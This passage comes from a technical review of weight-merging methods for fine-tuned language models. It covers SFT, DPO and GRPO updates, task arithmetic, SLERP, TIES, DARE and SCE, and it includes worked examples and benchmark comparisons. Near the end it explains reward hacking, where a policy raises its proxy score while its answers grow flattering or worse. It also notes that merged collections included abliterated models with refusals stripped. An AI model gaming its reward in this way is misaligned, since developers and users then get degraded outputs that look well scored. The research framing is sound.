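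Zhu and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the updates. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the sampled answers share cancels out. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining overlap between two tasks, which depends on how much the gradients vary within each group. In their runs, the cosine between the updates of different tasks was around 0.00001 for GRPO and at least 0.1 in absolute value for SFT. But Wu and colleagues found nearly perpendicular updates between reinforcement-learning models that merged badly, so direction can't be the whole explanation.

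### DPO runs

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, give a theoretical reason to expect DPO runs to merge well. They assume that the weights stay close enough to the anchor for the model's preferences to change linearly with them. For each pair i, define

Φ_i = β(∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)), with both gradients taken at θ0.

The vector Φ_i gives the direction that most increases the model's preference for the better answer. The change in that preference is approximately the inner product of Φ_i and τ, so DPO becomes ordinary logistic regression with the Φ's as inputs. If some update can rank every pair correctly, then by a known theorem, long training turns τ towards the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest preference across all pairs as large as possible. That direction is a weighted sum of the Φ's for only the hardest pairs.

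The theory has two kinds of sparsity: few pairs determine the final direction, and each Φ_i has few large entries because the two answers often share text, whose gradients cancel. Experiments partly support both. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total training weight after one epoch and 44% to 52% after three. In five models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries of a typical Φ_i were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for the corresponding SFT gradient.

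Even together, these facts do not guarantee a sparse update. The theorem limits the number of changed weights to the number of hard pairs times the number of large entries in each Φ_i. If each pair involves 5% of the weights, twenty pairs with no weights in common are enough to change every weight. A real preference dataset has thousands of pairs, so the update stays sparse only if the pairs involve mostly the same weights.

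Sasaki and Sato report that DPO reduces interference between two tasks by a factor of 11 to 35 relative to SFT. Some of this reduction may come from the definition, since Φ_i includes the factor β and the SFT gradient does not. With β = 0.1, this factor alone would make a tenfold difference. Their other measure, which is unaffected by this scaling, is the overlap between the 1% of weights with the largest average gradients for each task (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). For helpfulness and harmlessness in GPT-2 Medium, the overlap was 49.3% under SFT and 11.4% under DPO.

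They tested actual merges only on GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019. Merging the helpfulness and harmlessness runs lowered the DPO scores from 0.668 to 0.641 and from 0.645 to 0.619. The SFT scores fell from 0.631 to 0.521 and from 0.625 to 0.523. DPO also lost less when the partner was a run on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with labels from GPT-4. (For helpfulness, the paper prints an SFT loss of 0.096 in this case, but its own scores differ by 0.113.)

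These merges are easier than the ones a developer needs. The researchers used θ0 + λ(τ_1 + τ_2) and chose λ separately for each task, so the two scores for a pair of runs may come from two different merged models, whereas a released checkpoint has to use one λ for every task. GPT-2 Medium also lacks the reasoning and long-context skills that a current model might lose. The gradient measurements make it plausible that something similar happens at 9 billion parameters, but they describe the model at the start of training, before there is anything to merge.

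The type of preference data also matters. Sasaki and Sato point out that the cancellation may disappear if the two answers share no text. That could apply to SmolLM3, whose preferred and rejected reasoning came from two models of very different sizes. Developers who want small, compatible DPO updates might do better with pairs of similar answers, though none of these studies tested this.

None of these experiments merges an SFT, a DPO and a GRPO run from one anchor. Anyone who tries this should first compare the sizes of the updates. If two perpendicular updates have sizes 6.50 and 0.78, the larger one accounts for almost 99% of the plain average's squared distance from the anchor.

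### How long to train, and how many runs

Longer training generally means larger updates. In Ren's runs, both the norm and the conflict norm kept rising over about 120 steps. Wu and colleagues found that, in PPO runs on models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, the share of unchanged weights fell as training continued, while accuracy went up and down. The later part of a run can therefore make merging harder without improving the model being merged. DPO runs have another reason to stop early, because the pairs that dominate late training are those the model still gets wrong, and some of those pairs may be mislabelled.

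But if the runs stop too early, their weights will have changed little, and averaging may shrink that change further. None of these studies compared merges of the same runs at different training lengths, so the practical approach is to save checkpoints during training and try merging at more than one length.

The number of runs raises the same trade-off. In a plain average of k runs, each update gets a coefficient of 1/k. When the runs share a goal, the average keeps their common improvement in full. When five specialists are averaged, a skill that only one of them learned keeps a fifth of its update. Ren and colleagues merged up to five specialists with TIES and found that performance declined as they merged more, gradually for GRPO and steeply for SFT. Zhu and colleagues compared averaging four GRPO updates with adding them at full strength. Adding was slightly better, and in the smaller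 model it kept 71% of the gains, compared with 66% for averaging.

Leaving out one run at a time shows whether each is worth including. When Zhu and colleagues removed the science run from their four-way merge, the science score fell from 48.0 to 37.5, and the scores for mathematics, logic and code barely changed. Removing the code run lowered the code score from 18.4 to 13.1 and raised the mathematics score from 86.4 to 88.2. A run is a candidate for dropping if removing it doesn't lower the score on its own task.

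### Checkpoints from successive rounds

Developers often run DPO several times, using each round's model to generate the next round's answers. This produces a series of checkpoints, but usually only the latest is used again. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), Fu and Xue keep all the checkpoints and merge them into the reference model for the next round.

The method freezes the checkpoints and learns one number w_t for each. The coefficients are λ_t = e^(w_t) / Σ e^(w_s), so they are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the w's to make the merged model favour the preferred answers in a set of pairs as strongly as possible. This objective alone tends to put nearly all the weight on one checkpoint, so the loss also includes a bonus for entropy, which is highest when the coefficients are equal.

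Fu and Xue ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama-3.2-3B with 12,000 training examples. After each round, a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked the new answers, and Fu and Xue swapped 10% of the labels to imitate noisy data. GPT-4.1-nano then compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's. Ordinary iterative DPO won 56.8% of comparisons after the first round, 61.5% after the second and 59.7% after the third. After the third round, the version that used a plain average as the reference model won 63.7%, and the version that used an average with learned coefficients won 68.4%.

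The entropy bonus had a clear effect. Without it, the method came close to picking a single checkpoint, and its win rate was 63.0%. With a bonus five times the best setting, the coefficients were almost equal and the win rate was 64.8%. The benefit also appeared when no labels were swapped (70.8% against 63.9%), so it doesn't come only from handling noisy labels. When half the labels were wrong, neither method learned much.

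These results are encouraging for keeping old checkpoints, but they come from one small model, and Fu and Xue use the merge only as a reference model. Their final model is the last round's policy, and they don't report how well the merge itself performs. Merging in early checkpoints also keeps the reference closer to the SFT model, so part of the gain might come from a tighter constraint on the policy. A comparison with a reference model fixed at the SFT checkpoint for all three rounds would help to test this. A developer who learns coefficients this way for a released merge should use pairs that no run has trained on, or the method may give too much weight to the checkpoint that has memorised the most.

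### Unsuitable ingredients

Some runs are better left out of the average, such as those that started from a different anchor. This can happen by accident when a team has several similarly named SFT checkpoints. Subtracting the supposed anchor from the run's final weights usually reveals the mismatch. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rarely changes the token embeddings and almost never changes the normalisation layers, so widespread changes there suggest that a supposed GRPO run started from another checkpoint.

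An unusually large update is a warning sign. There is no universal limit, but updates from runs with the same recipe should be similar in size. For example, the three GRPO updates whose norms Ren and colleagues report lie between 0.64 and 0.78. A fourth with a norm of 3 would dominate a plain average, and it might be better to use an earlier checkpoint from that run.

A run may also have collapsed, so that its answers are repetitive or broken, or it may have learned reward hacking, which means raising its score without doing the task better. The training reward can keep rising in both cases, so it isn't enough to detect them. A falling DPO loss can also be misleading. In one of Sasaki and Sato's very long runs, the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers grew from 11.7 to 128.6, while the log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247 to −308. Some decline is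 common in DPO, but a steep one is a reason to read the model's answers before using it.

Giving a doubtful run a small coefficient is still risky, because an unwanted behaviour might carry over to the averaged model as easily as SmolLM3's long-context ability did. Adding more runs may not help. If they all trained against the same faulty reward model, they may have learned to exploit it in the same way, and averaging preserves what the runs have in common.

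## Methods for combining the weights

Suppose three runs from one anchor train a toy model with only four weights, and produce these updates:

τ_1 = (0.8, −0.3, 0, 0.2)

τ_2 = (0.6, 0.5, −0.1, 0)

τ_3 = (−0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.3)

Real updates are far smaller than these but have the same features. The runs move the first two weights in conflicting directions, hardly change the third, and never lower the fourth. A merging method combines the three updates into one, which the developer adds to the anchor θ0. The methods differ mainly in how far they move the model from the anchor and in which changes they discard.

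### Means and soups

The uniform mean gives each of K runs the same coefficient:

θ_merged = θ0 + (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_K) / K.

In the example, the uniform mean gives a merged update of (0.4, 0.2, −0.033, 0.167). A weighted mean replaces 1/K with coefficients w_1 to w_K that add up to 1, so a developer can give better runs more weight. With coefficients of ½, ¼ and ¼, the merged update becomes (0.5, 0.075, −0.025, 0.175).

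A single bad run can spoil a uniform mean. The greedy soup from *Model soups* deals with this by testing each run before including it:

1. Score every run on held-out validation data and sort the runs from best to worst.
2. Start with the best run.
3. Add the next run to the average, and keep it only if the validation score does not fall.
4. Repeat until every run has had one turn.

If τ_1 and τ_2 pass the test and τ_3 fails, the soup is the mean of the first two, (0.7, 0.1, −0.05, 0.1). If every run passes, the soup is the uniform mean, and if only the best run passes, the result is the same as ordinary model selection. The soup can't score below the best run on the validation data, though it can on new data.

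The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, 72 times with random settings. The best run scored 80.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, the uniform mean 80.0% and the greedy soup 81.0%. On five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of images, the uniform mean averaged 51.5%, the greedy soup 50.8% and the best run 47.8%. The weaker runs therefore helped in a way that the validation data, which came from ImageNet, did not measure. The greedy rule also needs a single score, so a developer merging a maths run with a safety run must first decide how to weight the two scores.

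An exponential moving average (EMA) works within a single run. It updates a second copy of the weights, m, after each training step:

m_t = ρ m_(t−1) + (1 − ρ) θ_t.

An exponential moving average (EMA) of checkpoints is a weighted mean whose coefficients shrink with age. A checkpoint from j steps ago has the coefficient (1 − ρ)ρ^j, where the decay ρ is usually just below 1. The average therefore covers roughly the last 1/(1 − ρ) steps, or 1,000 steps for ρ = 0.999. An EMA smooths out the noise of recent steps without storing old checkpoints. With ρ = 0 it is just the latest checkpoint, and if ρ rises over time as 1 − 1/t, it is the uniform mean of all checkpoints so far. If the three updates in the example came from successive checkpoints of one run, an EMA that started at the first of them with ρ = 0.5 would end at (0.25, 0.25, −0.025, 0.2).

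### How averaging shrinks updates

The mean of several updates is usually shorter than the updates. In the example, the updates have lengths (norms) of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.54, and their mean has a length of 0.48.

The size of this effect follows from the angles between the updates. Suppose that K updates all have length r and that the cosine between any two is c. The squared length of their sum has K terms of r² and K(K − 1) cross terms of c·r². Dividing by K² gives the squared length of the mean, so

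length of the mean = r √((1 + (K − 1)c) / K).

The component of the mean along any one update, which measures how much of that run's change survives, is

(r + (K − 1)c·r) / K = r (1 + (K − 1)c) / K.

If five runs each produce an update of length r, and every pair of updates has cosine similarity c = 0.1, the mean update has length 0.53r and a component of 0.28r along each individual update. These values fall to 0.45r and 0.2r if the updates are perpendicular, and both equal r if the updates are identical.

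Whether the shrinkage helps depends on what the runs don't have in common. Write each update as s + e_i, where all runs share s, and the individual parts e_i are perpendicular to s and to each other. Then c = ‖s‖²/r². With r = 1 and c = 0.1, the shared part has length 0.32 and each individual part has length 0.95. Averaging five updates keeps s in full but shrinks the combined individual parts to 0.95/√5, or 0.42. The shared part's portion of the squared length therefore rises from 10% in each update to 36% in the mean.

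If the runs differ only in their seeds, the individual parts are mostly accidents of training, so removing them improves the model. *Model soups* provides some evidence for this, since averaging pairs of runs trained on the same task tended to help more when the angle between their updates was wider. But if e_1 contains what one run learned about code and e_2 what another learned about mathematics, averaging leaves a fifth of each.

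### Task arithmetic

The simplest remedy for shrinkage is a larger coefficient. Task arithmetic adds the updates and multiplies the sum by a scale λ:

θ_merged = θ0 + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_K).

Setting λ = 1/K gives the uniform mean, and λ = 1 gives the full sum, which is (1.2, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5) in the example. Setting λ = 0.4 gives (0.48, 0.24, −0.04, 0.2). For a single run, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model.

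Restoring each run's change to full strength moves the merged model further from the anchor than any of the runs. With five updates and c = 0.1, the developer has to multiply the mean by 1/0.28, or 3.6, to bring its component along each update back to r. The merged update is then 1.9r long, almost twice the length of each run's update.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* tested the method on eight image-classification tasks. Adding pairs of updates kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The updates were close to perpendicular, except between similar tasks such as reading handwritten digits and house numbers. The researchers suggest this is why they interfered so little.

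A negative λ pushes a model away from what a run learned. In the same study, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting update from the original model. The share of the model's outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

The right scale varies between models, and a default λ that beats the uniform mean on one model can do worse than it on another. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) merged eight image specialists, so the uniform mean corresponds to λ = 0.125. On the smaller of two models, the mean scored 65.8%, task arithmetic with the recommended λ of 0.4 scored 60.4%, and task arithmetic with λ tuned on validation data scored 70.1%. On the larger model, the corresponding figures were 79.6%, 83.3% and 84.5%.

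### Spherical interpolation

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) combines two vectors by following an arc instead of a straight line. Ken Shoemake introduced it in 1985 to animate rotations. If Ω is the angle between vectors a and b, and t runs from 0 to 1, then

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] b.

SLERP is meant to prevent the loss of length that linear interpolation causes. It follows an arc between two vectors of equal length, so every point keeps that length, whereas the midpoint of a straight line between them is shorter. When the angle Ω between the vectors is small, sin x is almost equal to x, so the coefficients are approximately 1 − t and t, as in linear interpolation.

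SLERP nearly always gives almost the same result as averaging when a developer applies it to whole sets of weights from a common anchor. Ren and colleagues measured a length of 6.50 for the SFT mathematics update of a model with 8 billion weights. If those weights have a typical size of 0.01, the whole weight vector has a length of about 900. Two models with perpendicular updates of 6.50 are then 9.2 apart, and the angle between them, measured from the origin, is about 0.6°. At the midpoint, SLERP gives each model a coefficient of 0.500007 instead of 0.5. For GRPO updates with a length of 0.78, the angle is about 0.07°. If a developer reports that SLERP beat averaging on such models, the gain probably came from a difference in coefficients or from noise.

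SLERP differs from plain averaging when it is applied to the updates, because the angle between them is large. For perpendicular updates of equal length r, the midpoint coefficients are 0.71 rather than 0.5, so the merged update has length r instead of 0.71r. In the example, the angle between τ_1 and τ_2 is 61° and the coefficients are 0.58, which gives (0.81, 0.12, −0.06, 0.12), compared with a mean of (0.7, 0.1, −0.05, 0.1). WARP, a reinforcement-learning method, applies SLERP to the updates and also keeps an EMA of the weights.

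At the midpoint, SLERP points in the same direction as the mean and only changes its length, so task arithmetic with a suitable λ gives the same model. It restores noise along with skill, which defeats the purpose of averaging runs that differ only in seed. SLERP also merges only two models at a time, so a developer with three has to merge two and then add the third, and the result can depend on the order.

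### TIES

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES for specialists, where they saw two causes of damage besides plain dilution. Most entries in an update matter little, yet they pull down the average at positions where another run made an important change. Runs also push some weights in opposite directions. TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) has a step for each problem:

1. Trim. In each update, keep the largest k% of entries by absolute size and set the rest to zero.
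2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign.

If τ̂_i is a trimmed update and A is the set of runs that agree with the elected sign at a given weight, the merged entry is

τ_merged = (1/|A|) Σ_(i in A) τ̂_i,

and the final model is θ0 + λ τ_merged. Keeping the two largest entries of each update in the example gives

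(0.8, −0.3, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0, 0.3).

The totals are 1.4, 0.6, 0 and 0.3. All the nonzero totals are positive, so the method discards the −0.3. Averaging the remaining values gives (0.7, 0.45, 0, 0.3).

TIES chooses the sign for each parameter by adding up the sizes of the changes in each direction, so one large change can override several small ones. If a run has small updates, TIES discards most of those that conflict in sign with other runs' updates, which would be a problem when merging a short safety run with a long SFT run. In the example, TIES discards τ_1's second-largest change.

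A published λ means little without the divisor, which differs between papers. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the same formula as Yadav and colleagues, dividing by the number of runs that agree. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) prints the formula with the total number of runs as the divisor, which would change the example's result to (0.467, 0.3, 0, 0.1).

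When nothing is trimmed, no entries are zero and all the signs agree, TIES gives the uniform mean of the updates times λ. With only one update, TIES just trims and scales it, since there are no signs to reconcile or values to average. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) used TIES this way, with a vision-language model as the anchor and a language model as the only ingredient.

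In the original tests of TIES, Yadav and colleagues merged seven versions of T5-large, an older text model, each trained on a different language task. Tuned TIES scored 76.9, compared with 73.3 for tuned task arithmetic and 59.6 for the uniform mean. A single model trained on all seven tasks scored 88.1, so TIES closed only part of the gap between the uniform mean and that model.

Their ablation suggests that much of the benefit came from length. They removed one component at a time, both from a merge of T5-base models and from a merge of (IA)³ specialists, which train only small vectors that rescale a model's activations:

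| Version | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Trimmed zeros counted in the mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |

The last two changes mainly affect the length of the merged update, and they lower performance the most. In the four-weight example, the TIES result is also much longer than the mean, by a factor of 1.85, but the cosine between them is 0.99, so TIES barely changes the direction.

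Sign election has more potential than the ablation implies. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a jointly trained (IA)³ model instead of electing them, the merge scored 72.0, compared with 66.4 for ordinary TIES and 73.1 for the joint model. This suggests that the vote often picks the wrong sign. Taking signs from a joint model isn't practical, though, since a developer who has one has little need for the merge.

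### DARE

Yu, Yu and colleagues introduced DARE (drop and rescale) in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) to make updates sparser before merging. DARE sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which keeps each entry's expected value unchanged. They found that they could drop 90% or even 99% of the entries in an SFT update without losing the model's abilities.

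DARE should work when the changes to many weights push a unit's output the same way. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, and fine-tuning changed each of its weights by 0.001. If all the changes push the output the same way, they shift it by 4.1. With p = 0.9, DARE introduces a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √(p/(1 − p)) × √4096, or 0.19, which is under 5% of the effect. If the changes push in random directions, they typically add up to only 0.064, and the error is three times as large as the effect.

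DARE makes updates sparse in the hope that they will rarely change the same weight when merged. With p = 0.9, two updates both keep an entry at only 1% of positions. But a layer still adds up the contributions of all its weights, and DARE leaves that sum unchanged on average, so it cannot correct a λ that is too large. It also makes each update longer, by a factor of about 1/√(1 − p), or 3.2 at p = 0.9.

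DARE needs another method to combine the thinned updates. With p = 0 it changes nothing. DARE followed by a mean equals the plain mean when averaged over many random draws, but a single draw can be quite different. For example, with p = 0.5, τ_1 might keep its first and fourth entries, τ_2 its second and third, and τ_3 its first and second. After doubling, the updates are (1.6, 0, 0, 0.4), (0, 1.0, −0.2, 0) and (−0.4, 0.8, 0, 0), and their mean is (0.4, 0.6, −0.067, 0.133). The second entry is three times as large as in the plain mean. Such differences mostly balance out over billions of weights, but the exact model depends on the random seed.

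### SCE

SCE (select, calculate, erase) chooses its own coefficients. Wan and colleagues developed it to fuse chat models, and it works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Select the positions where the updates vary most between runs, and set all others to zero.
2. Calculate a coefficient for each run from the squares of its remaining entries, w_i = ‖τ̂_i‖² / (‖τ̂_1‖² + … + ‖τ̂_K‖²).
3. Erase the entries whose sign goes against the total at that position, then add up the rest with their coefficients.

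If SCE treats the four weights as one matrix and selects half the positions, it keeps the first two, where the runs differ most. The runs' sums of squares at those positions are 0.73, 0.61 and 0.20, so their coefficients are 0.47, 0.40 and 0.13. After SCE erases the −0.2 and the −0.3, the weighted sum is (0.62, 0.25, 0, 0). Some software then divides each entry by the sum of the coefficients of the runs that survived at that position, as TIES does, which gives (0.71, 0.48, 0, 0).

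SCE is meant to find the weights where the models' skills differ, without a search over coefficients. If runs with a common goal all make the same change to a weight, the variance there is zero, so SCE discards the change on which the runs agree most. The squared coefficients also favour long updates. A run whose update is twice as long as another's gets four times the coefficient, and its larger entries further increase its contribution to the sum. Meituan prevents this by normalising the LongCat updates. SCE is the same as the uniform mean if it selects every position, no signs conflict, and the updates have equal lengths within each matrix.

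| Method | Merged update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mean | (0.4, 0.2, −0.033, 0.167) | 0.48 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | (0.48, 0.24, −0.04, 0.2) | 0.57 |
| SCE, half the positions | (0.62, 0.25, 0, 0) | 0.67 |
| DARE and mean, one draw | (0.4, 0.6, −0.067, 0.133) | 0.74 |
| TIES, two entries each, λ = 1 | (0.7, 0.45, 0, 0.3) | 0.88 |
| Full sum | (1.2, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5) | 1.44 |

### Practical conditions

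All of these methods combine weights position by position, so the models need the same layers with the same dimensions. They also need the same vocabulary, which depends on the tokenizer, the tool that splits text into tokens. If a developer adds special tokens in one run, for example to mark tool calls, the vocabularies no longer match. The embedding matrix then has extra rows, and if two runs use the same row for different tokens, averaging mixes unrelated meanings. The developer can avoid this by adding every special token to the anchor before the runs begin. The runs should also share a chat template, the pattern of markers around each message, since the merged model will be used with only one.

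Mixture-of-experts models, such as LongCat-Flash-Thinking, need an additional check. In each layer, a small router scores a set of subnetworks (experts) and sends each token to those with the highest scores. Runs from one anchor keep the experts in the same order, so averaging the runs is possible in principle. But the averaged router can pick an expert that none of the runs would have picked. Suppose the router picks one expert per token, and for some token, run A's router gives three experts the scores 2.0, 0 and 1.6, while run B's gives them 0, 2.0 and 1.6. Run A picks the first expert and run B the second. The averaged router gives 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6, so it picks the third. Freezing the router during the runs prevents this kind of averaging error but removes some flexibility in training. Otherwise, the developer can compare the merged model's routing with that of the models that were averaged.

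The average of five rank-16 LoRA updates can have a rank of up to 80, so it generally doesn't fit into another rank-16 adapter. The developer can stack the five adapters into one of rank 80 or add the average to the full weights. Trimming and sign election, like averaging, should use the product BA of each adapter's two matrices.

Rounding can undo small changes when weights are averaged. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If one of five runs moved a weight by a single step and the other four didn't change it, the mean moves it by a fifth of a step, and rounding returns it to the anchor's value. GRPO updates are especially likely to be lost this way, since most of their changes are tiny. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits avoids additional errors during the calculation, but it doesn't prevent this loss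 if the final checkpoint is in bfloat16.

MergeKit, the library that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3, implements most of these methods. The developer lists the models, the method and its settings in a short file. The program then processes the weights piece by piece, so merging doesn't need the hardware that training does. Changing one of the settings can turn one method into another.

### What systematic comparisons found

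Hitit and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of merging methods. They took four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. The collections were deliberately varied, with models for medicine, finance, Russian, Italian, tool use and theorem proving. For most merge sizes, they sampled 15 combinations of models, and they scored each merge on 16 benchmarks.

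Several methods more elaborate than task arithmetic and TIES were also tested. Model Stock moves the mean back towards the anchor by an amount that depends on the angles between the updates. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting break each matrix of changes into directions, each with its own strength. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of each update and makes them perpendicular to those of the other updates. Iso-C gives all directions of the summed update the same strength, and Subspace Boosting raises the weak ones.

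The table shows the average change in score relative to the starting model, in percentage points. The share of merges that improved on the starting model is in brackets.

| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.74 (100%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.09 (82%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.18 (87%) | +0.13 (75%) |
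| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 (23%) | −0.37 (63%) | +1.07 (100%) |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −2.04 (8%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.97 (12%) | −5.36 (0%) |

Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the methods, gives reliable gains. The gains are small, but they are hard to attribute to a few strong fine-tuned models, since only a quarter of those models beat their starting model. When combining four or more fine-tuned models, task arithmetic also beat the best single one for three of the four starting models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, for which one fine-tuned model was unusually good.

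The winning method was, in effect, the uniform mean. The researchers switched on a MergeKit setting that divides the sum of the updates by the sum of their coefficients. With every coefficient at 1 and λ = 1, this gives each of 12 models a coefficient of 1/12. Performance was roughly flat for λ between 0.1 and 1.9 and fell sharply at λ = 10, which adds 83% of every update. Without the division, performance fell quickly within the usual range of λ. The two results agree, because without the division λ = 1 adds the full sum of the updates, which is 12 times the mean.

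The shrinkage formula explains why the mean was so safe. The updates were nearly perpendicular, so if all 12 had length r, their mean would be about 0.29r long. The formula also explains why Model Stock did so little. Model Stock multiplies the mean by t = Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c), the share of the mean's squared length that comes from the shared part s (0.36 for five updates with c = 0.1). This multiplier best estimates s if everything else is noise. When the updates are perpendicular, t is zero and Model Stock returns the anchor.

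TIES is harder to judge from this study because the researchers set λ to 0.1, a tenth of its normal strength, which keeps the merge close to the starting model almost regardless of which models are merged. They chose this value, the lowest in their sweep, because accuracy fell as λ rose. Their explanation is that unrelated updates cancel in a mean, whereas trimming and sign election prevent cancellation and so preserve large changes that don't belong to any common skill. This fits the purpose of TIES, which is to protect the individual parts of updates, and doing so helps if those parts are skills but hurts if they are noise.

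Iso-C and TSV-Merge, which ran at λ = 1, moved the weights much further than the other methods did, often several times as far. Hitit and colleagues attribute the two methods' losses to this distance. Smaller coefficients might have reduced the damage. Distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Ren and colleagues found that moving a specialist's weights as far as a merge would, but in a random direction, barely affected its performance.

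The scores are also weak evidence of how well the merged models handle conversation, long reasoning or code, because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and the researchers did not use chat templates. All four collections included at least one "abliterated" model, which had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. None of the 16 benchmarks measures refusals, so a merged model could have scored higher while being less safe.

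In a smaller test, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical and three mathematical models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a merge of all six did about as well in each field as a merge of only the three models from that field. This suggests little interference between the two fields. But they compared merges with other merges, so the result doesn't establish how much of each specialist model's ability the merged model retained.

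Other recent work, though narrower, is also unfavourable to the more elaborate methods. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested merging on a small model that answers multiple-choice questions in one pass, using 156 models from one checkpoint. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, a four-way average stayed within 2.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned model, while full sums of the updates lost up to 7.7 points. Applying DARE to the full sum lowered the score by 0.4 points, a small change that is expected because DARE leaves the sum unchanged on average. The study used synthetic data with labels written by a language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to chat models.

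*Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) reports that TIES alone consistently failed to produce usable output in preliminary tests with two models. The paper suggests unstable handling of sign conflicts as the likely cause, but doesn't test this.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that, for specialists all trained with GRPO, a plain average scored well below TIES, SCE and task arithmetic, which were within a point of each other. This is the opposite of the result on untidy public models, but both results follow from the shrinkage argument. Averaging specialists with distinct skills dilutes their updates and lowers the score, and any method that restores the length of the updates recovers most of the loss.

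Comparisons can also favour methods with more settings. *DARTS* (2026) merged three public versions of Llama 2 and tried five configurations of task arithmetic, 22 weighted averages, 42 versions of TIES and 60 of DARE, then kept the best of each by its benchmark score. The best of 60 attempts will tend to beat the best of five even if the methods are equally good. A fair test tunes the plain mean as thoroughly, by also searching over λ, and scores the winners on data not used in the search.

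## Averaging reward models and policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the score that training maximises can be wrong, because the reward model that produces it learns from a limited number of comparisons. It may, for example, score a longer answer higher when the extra length adds nothing. Training then reinforces answers that score highly by mistake along with the good ones. In reward hacking, the score of the policy (the language model in training) keeps rising while its answers get worse by the developer's intended standard, perhaps becoming long-winded, flattering or ungrammatical.

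Averaging might help because separately trained models make partly different mistakes. WARM averages reward models, while Rewarded Soups and WARP average policies. SALSA averages SFT models and uses the result as the reference model for the KL penalty.

### Reward against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward hacking with two reward models. The policy trained against a proxy model, while a "gold" model stood in for the true standard. As the policy moved away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

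R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when KL is about 20, and by a KL of about 148 the whole gain has gone.

DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits this curve to DPO and its relatives, using win rates from GPT-4 as the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same curve and examines how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

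A higher reward alone is weak evidence that a method is better, because a policy can usually get one by training for longer. If policy A scores 8 at a KL of 50 and policy B scores 7 at a KL of 20, A may just be further along the same curve of reward against KL. If B instead scores 8 at a KL of 20, it has gained as much reward as A with less change to its outputs, which is evidence of a more efficient method, provided that both policies come from the same kind of optimisation. Gao and his co-authors found that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

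The choice of reward on the vertical axis also matters. In the same study, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward. A better curve is therefore convincing only if the reward comes from a judge that the policy did not train against.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose that reward model i gives an answer the score q + c + u_i. Here q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the reward models share, and u_i is an error specific to model i. If the specific errors are independent, averaging the scores of K models leaves an error with variance

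σ_c² + σ_u² / K.

The second term shrinks as K grows, while the first stays the same. Take a shared variance of 0.3 and a specific variance of 0.7, with true quality varying by 1 across answers. If everything follows a normal distribution and the averaged score picks the best of 1,000 answers, the results are:

| Reward models averaged | Error variance | True quality of the chosen answer | Amount by which the score overstates it |
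|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 2.52 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 2.72 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 2.77 | 1.02 |
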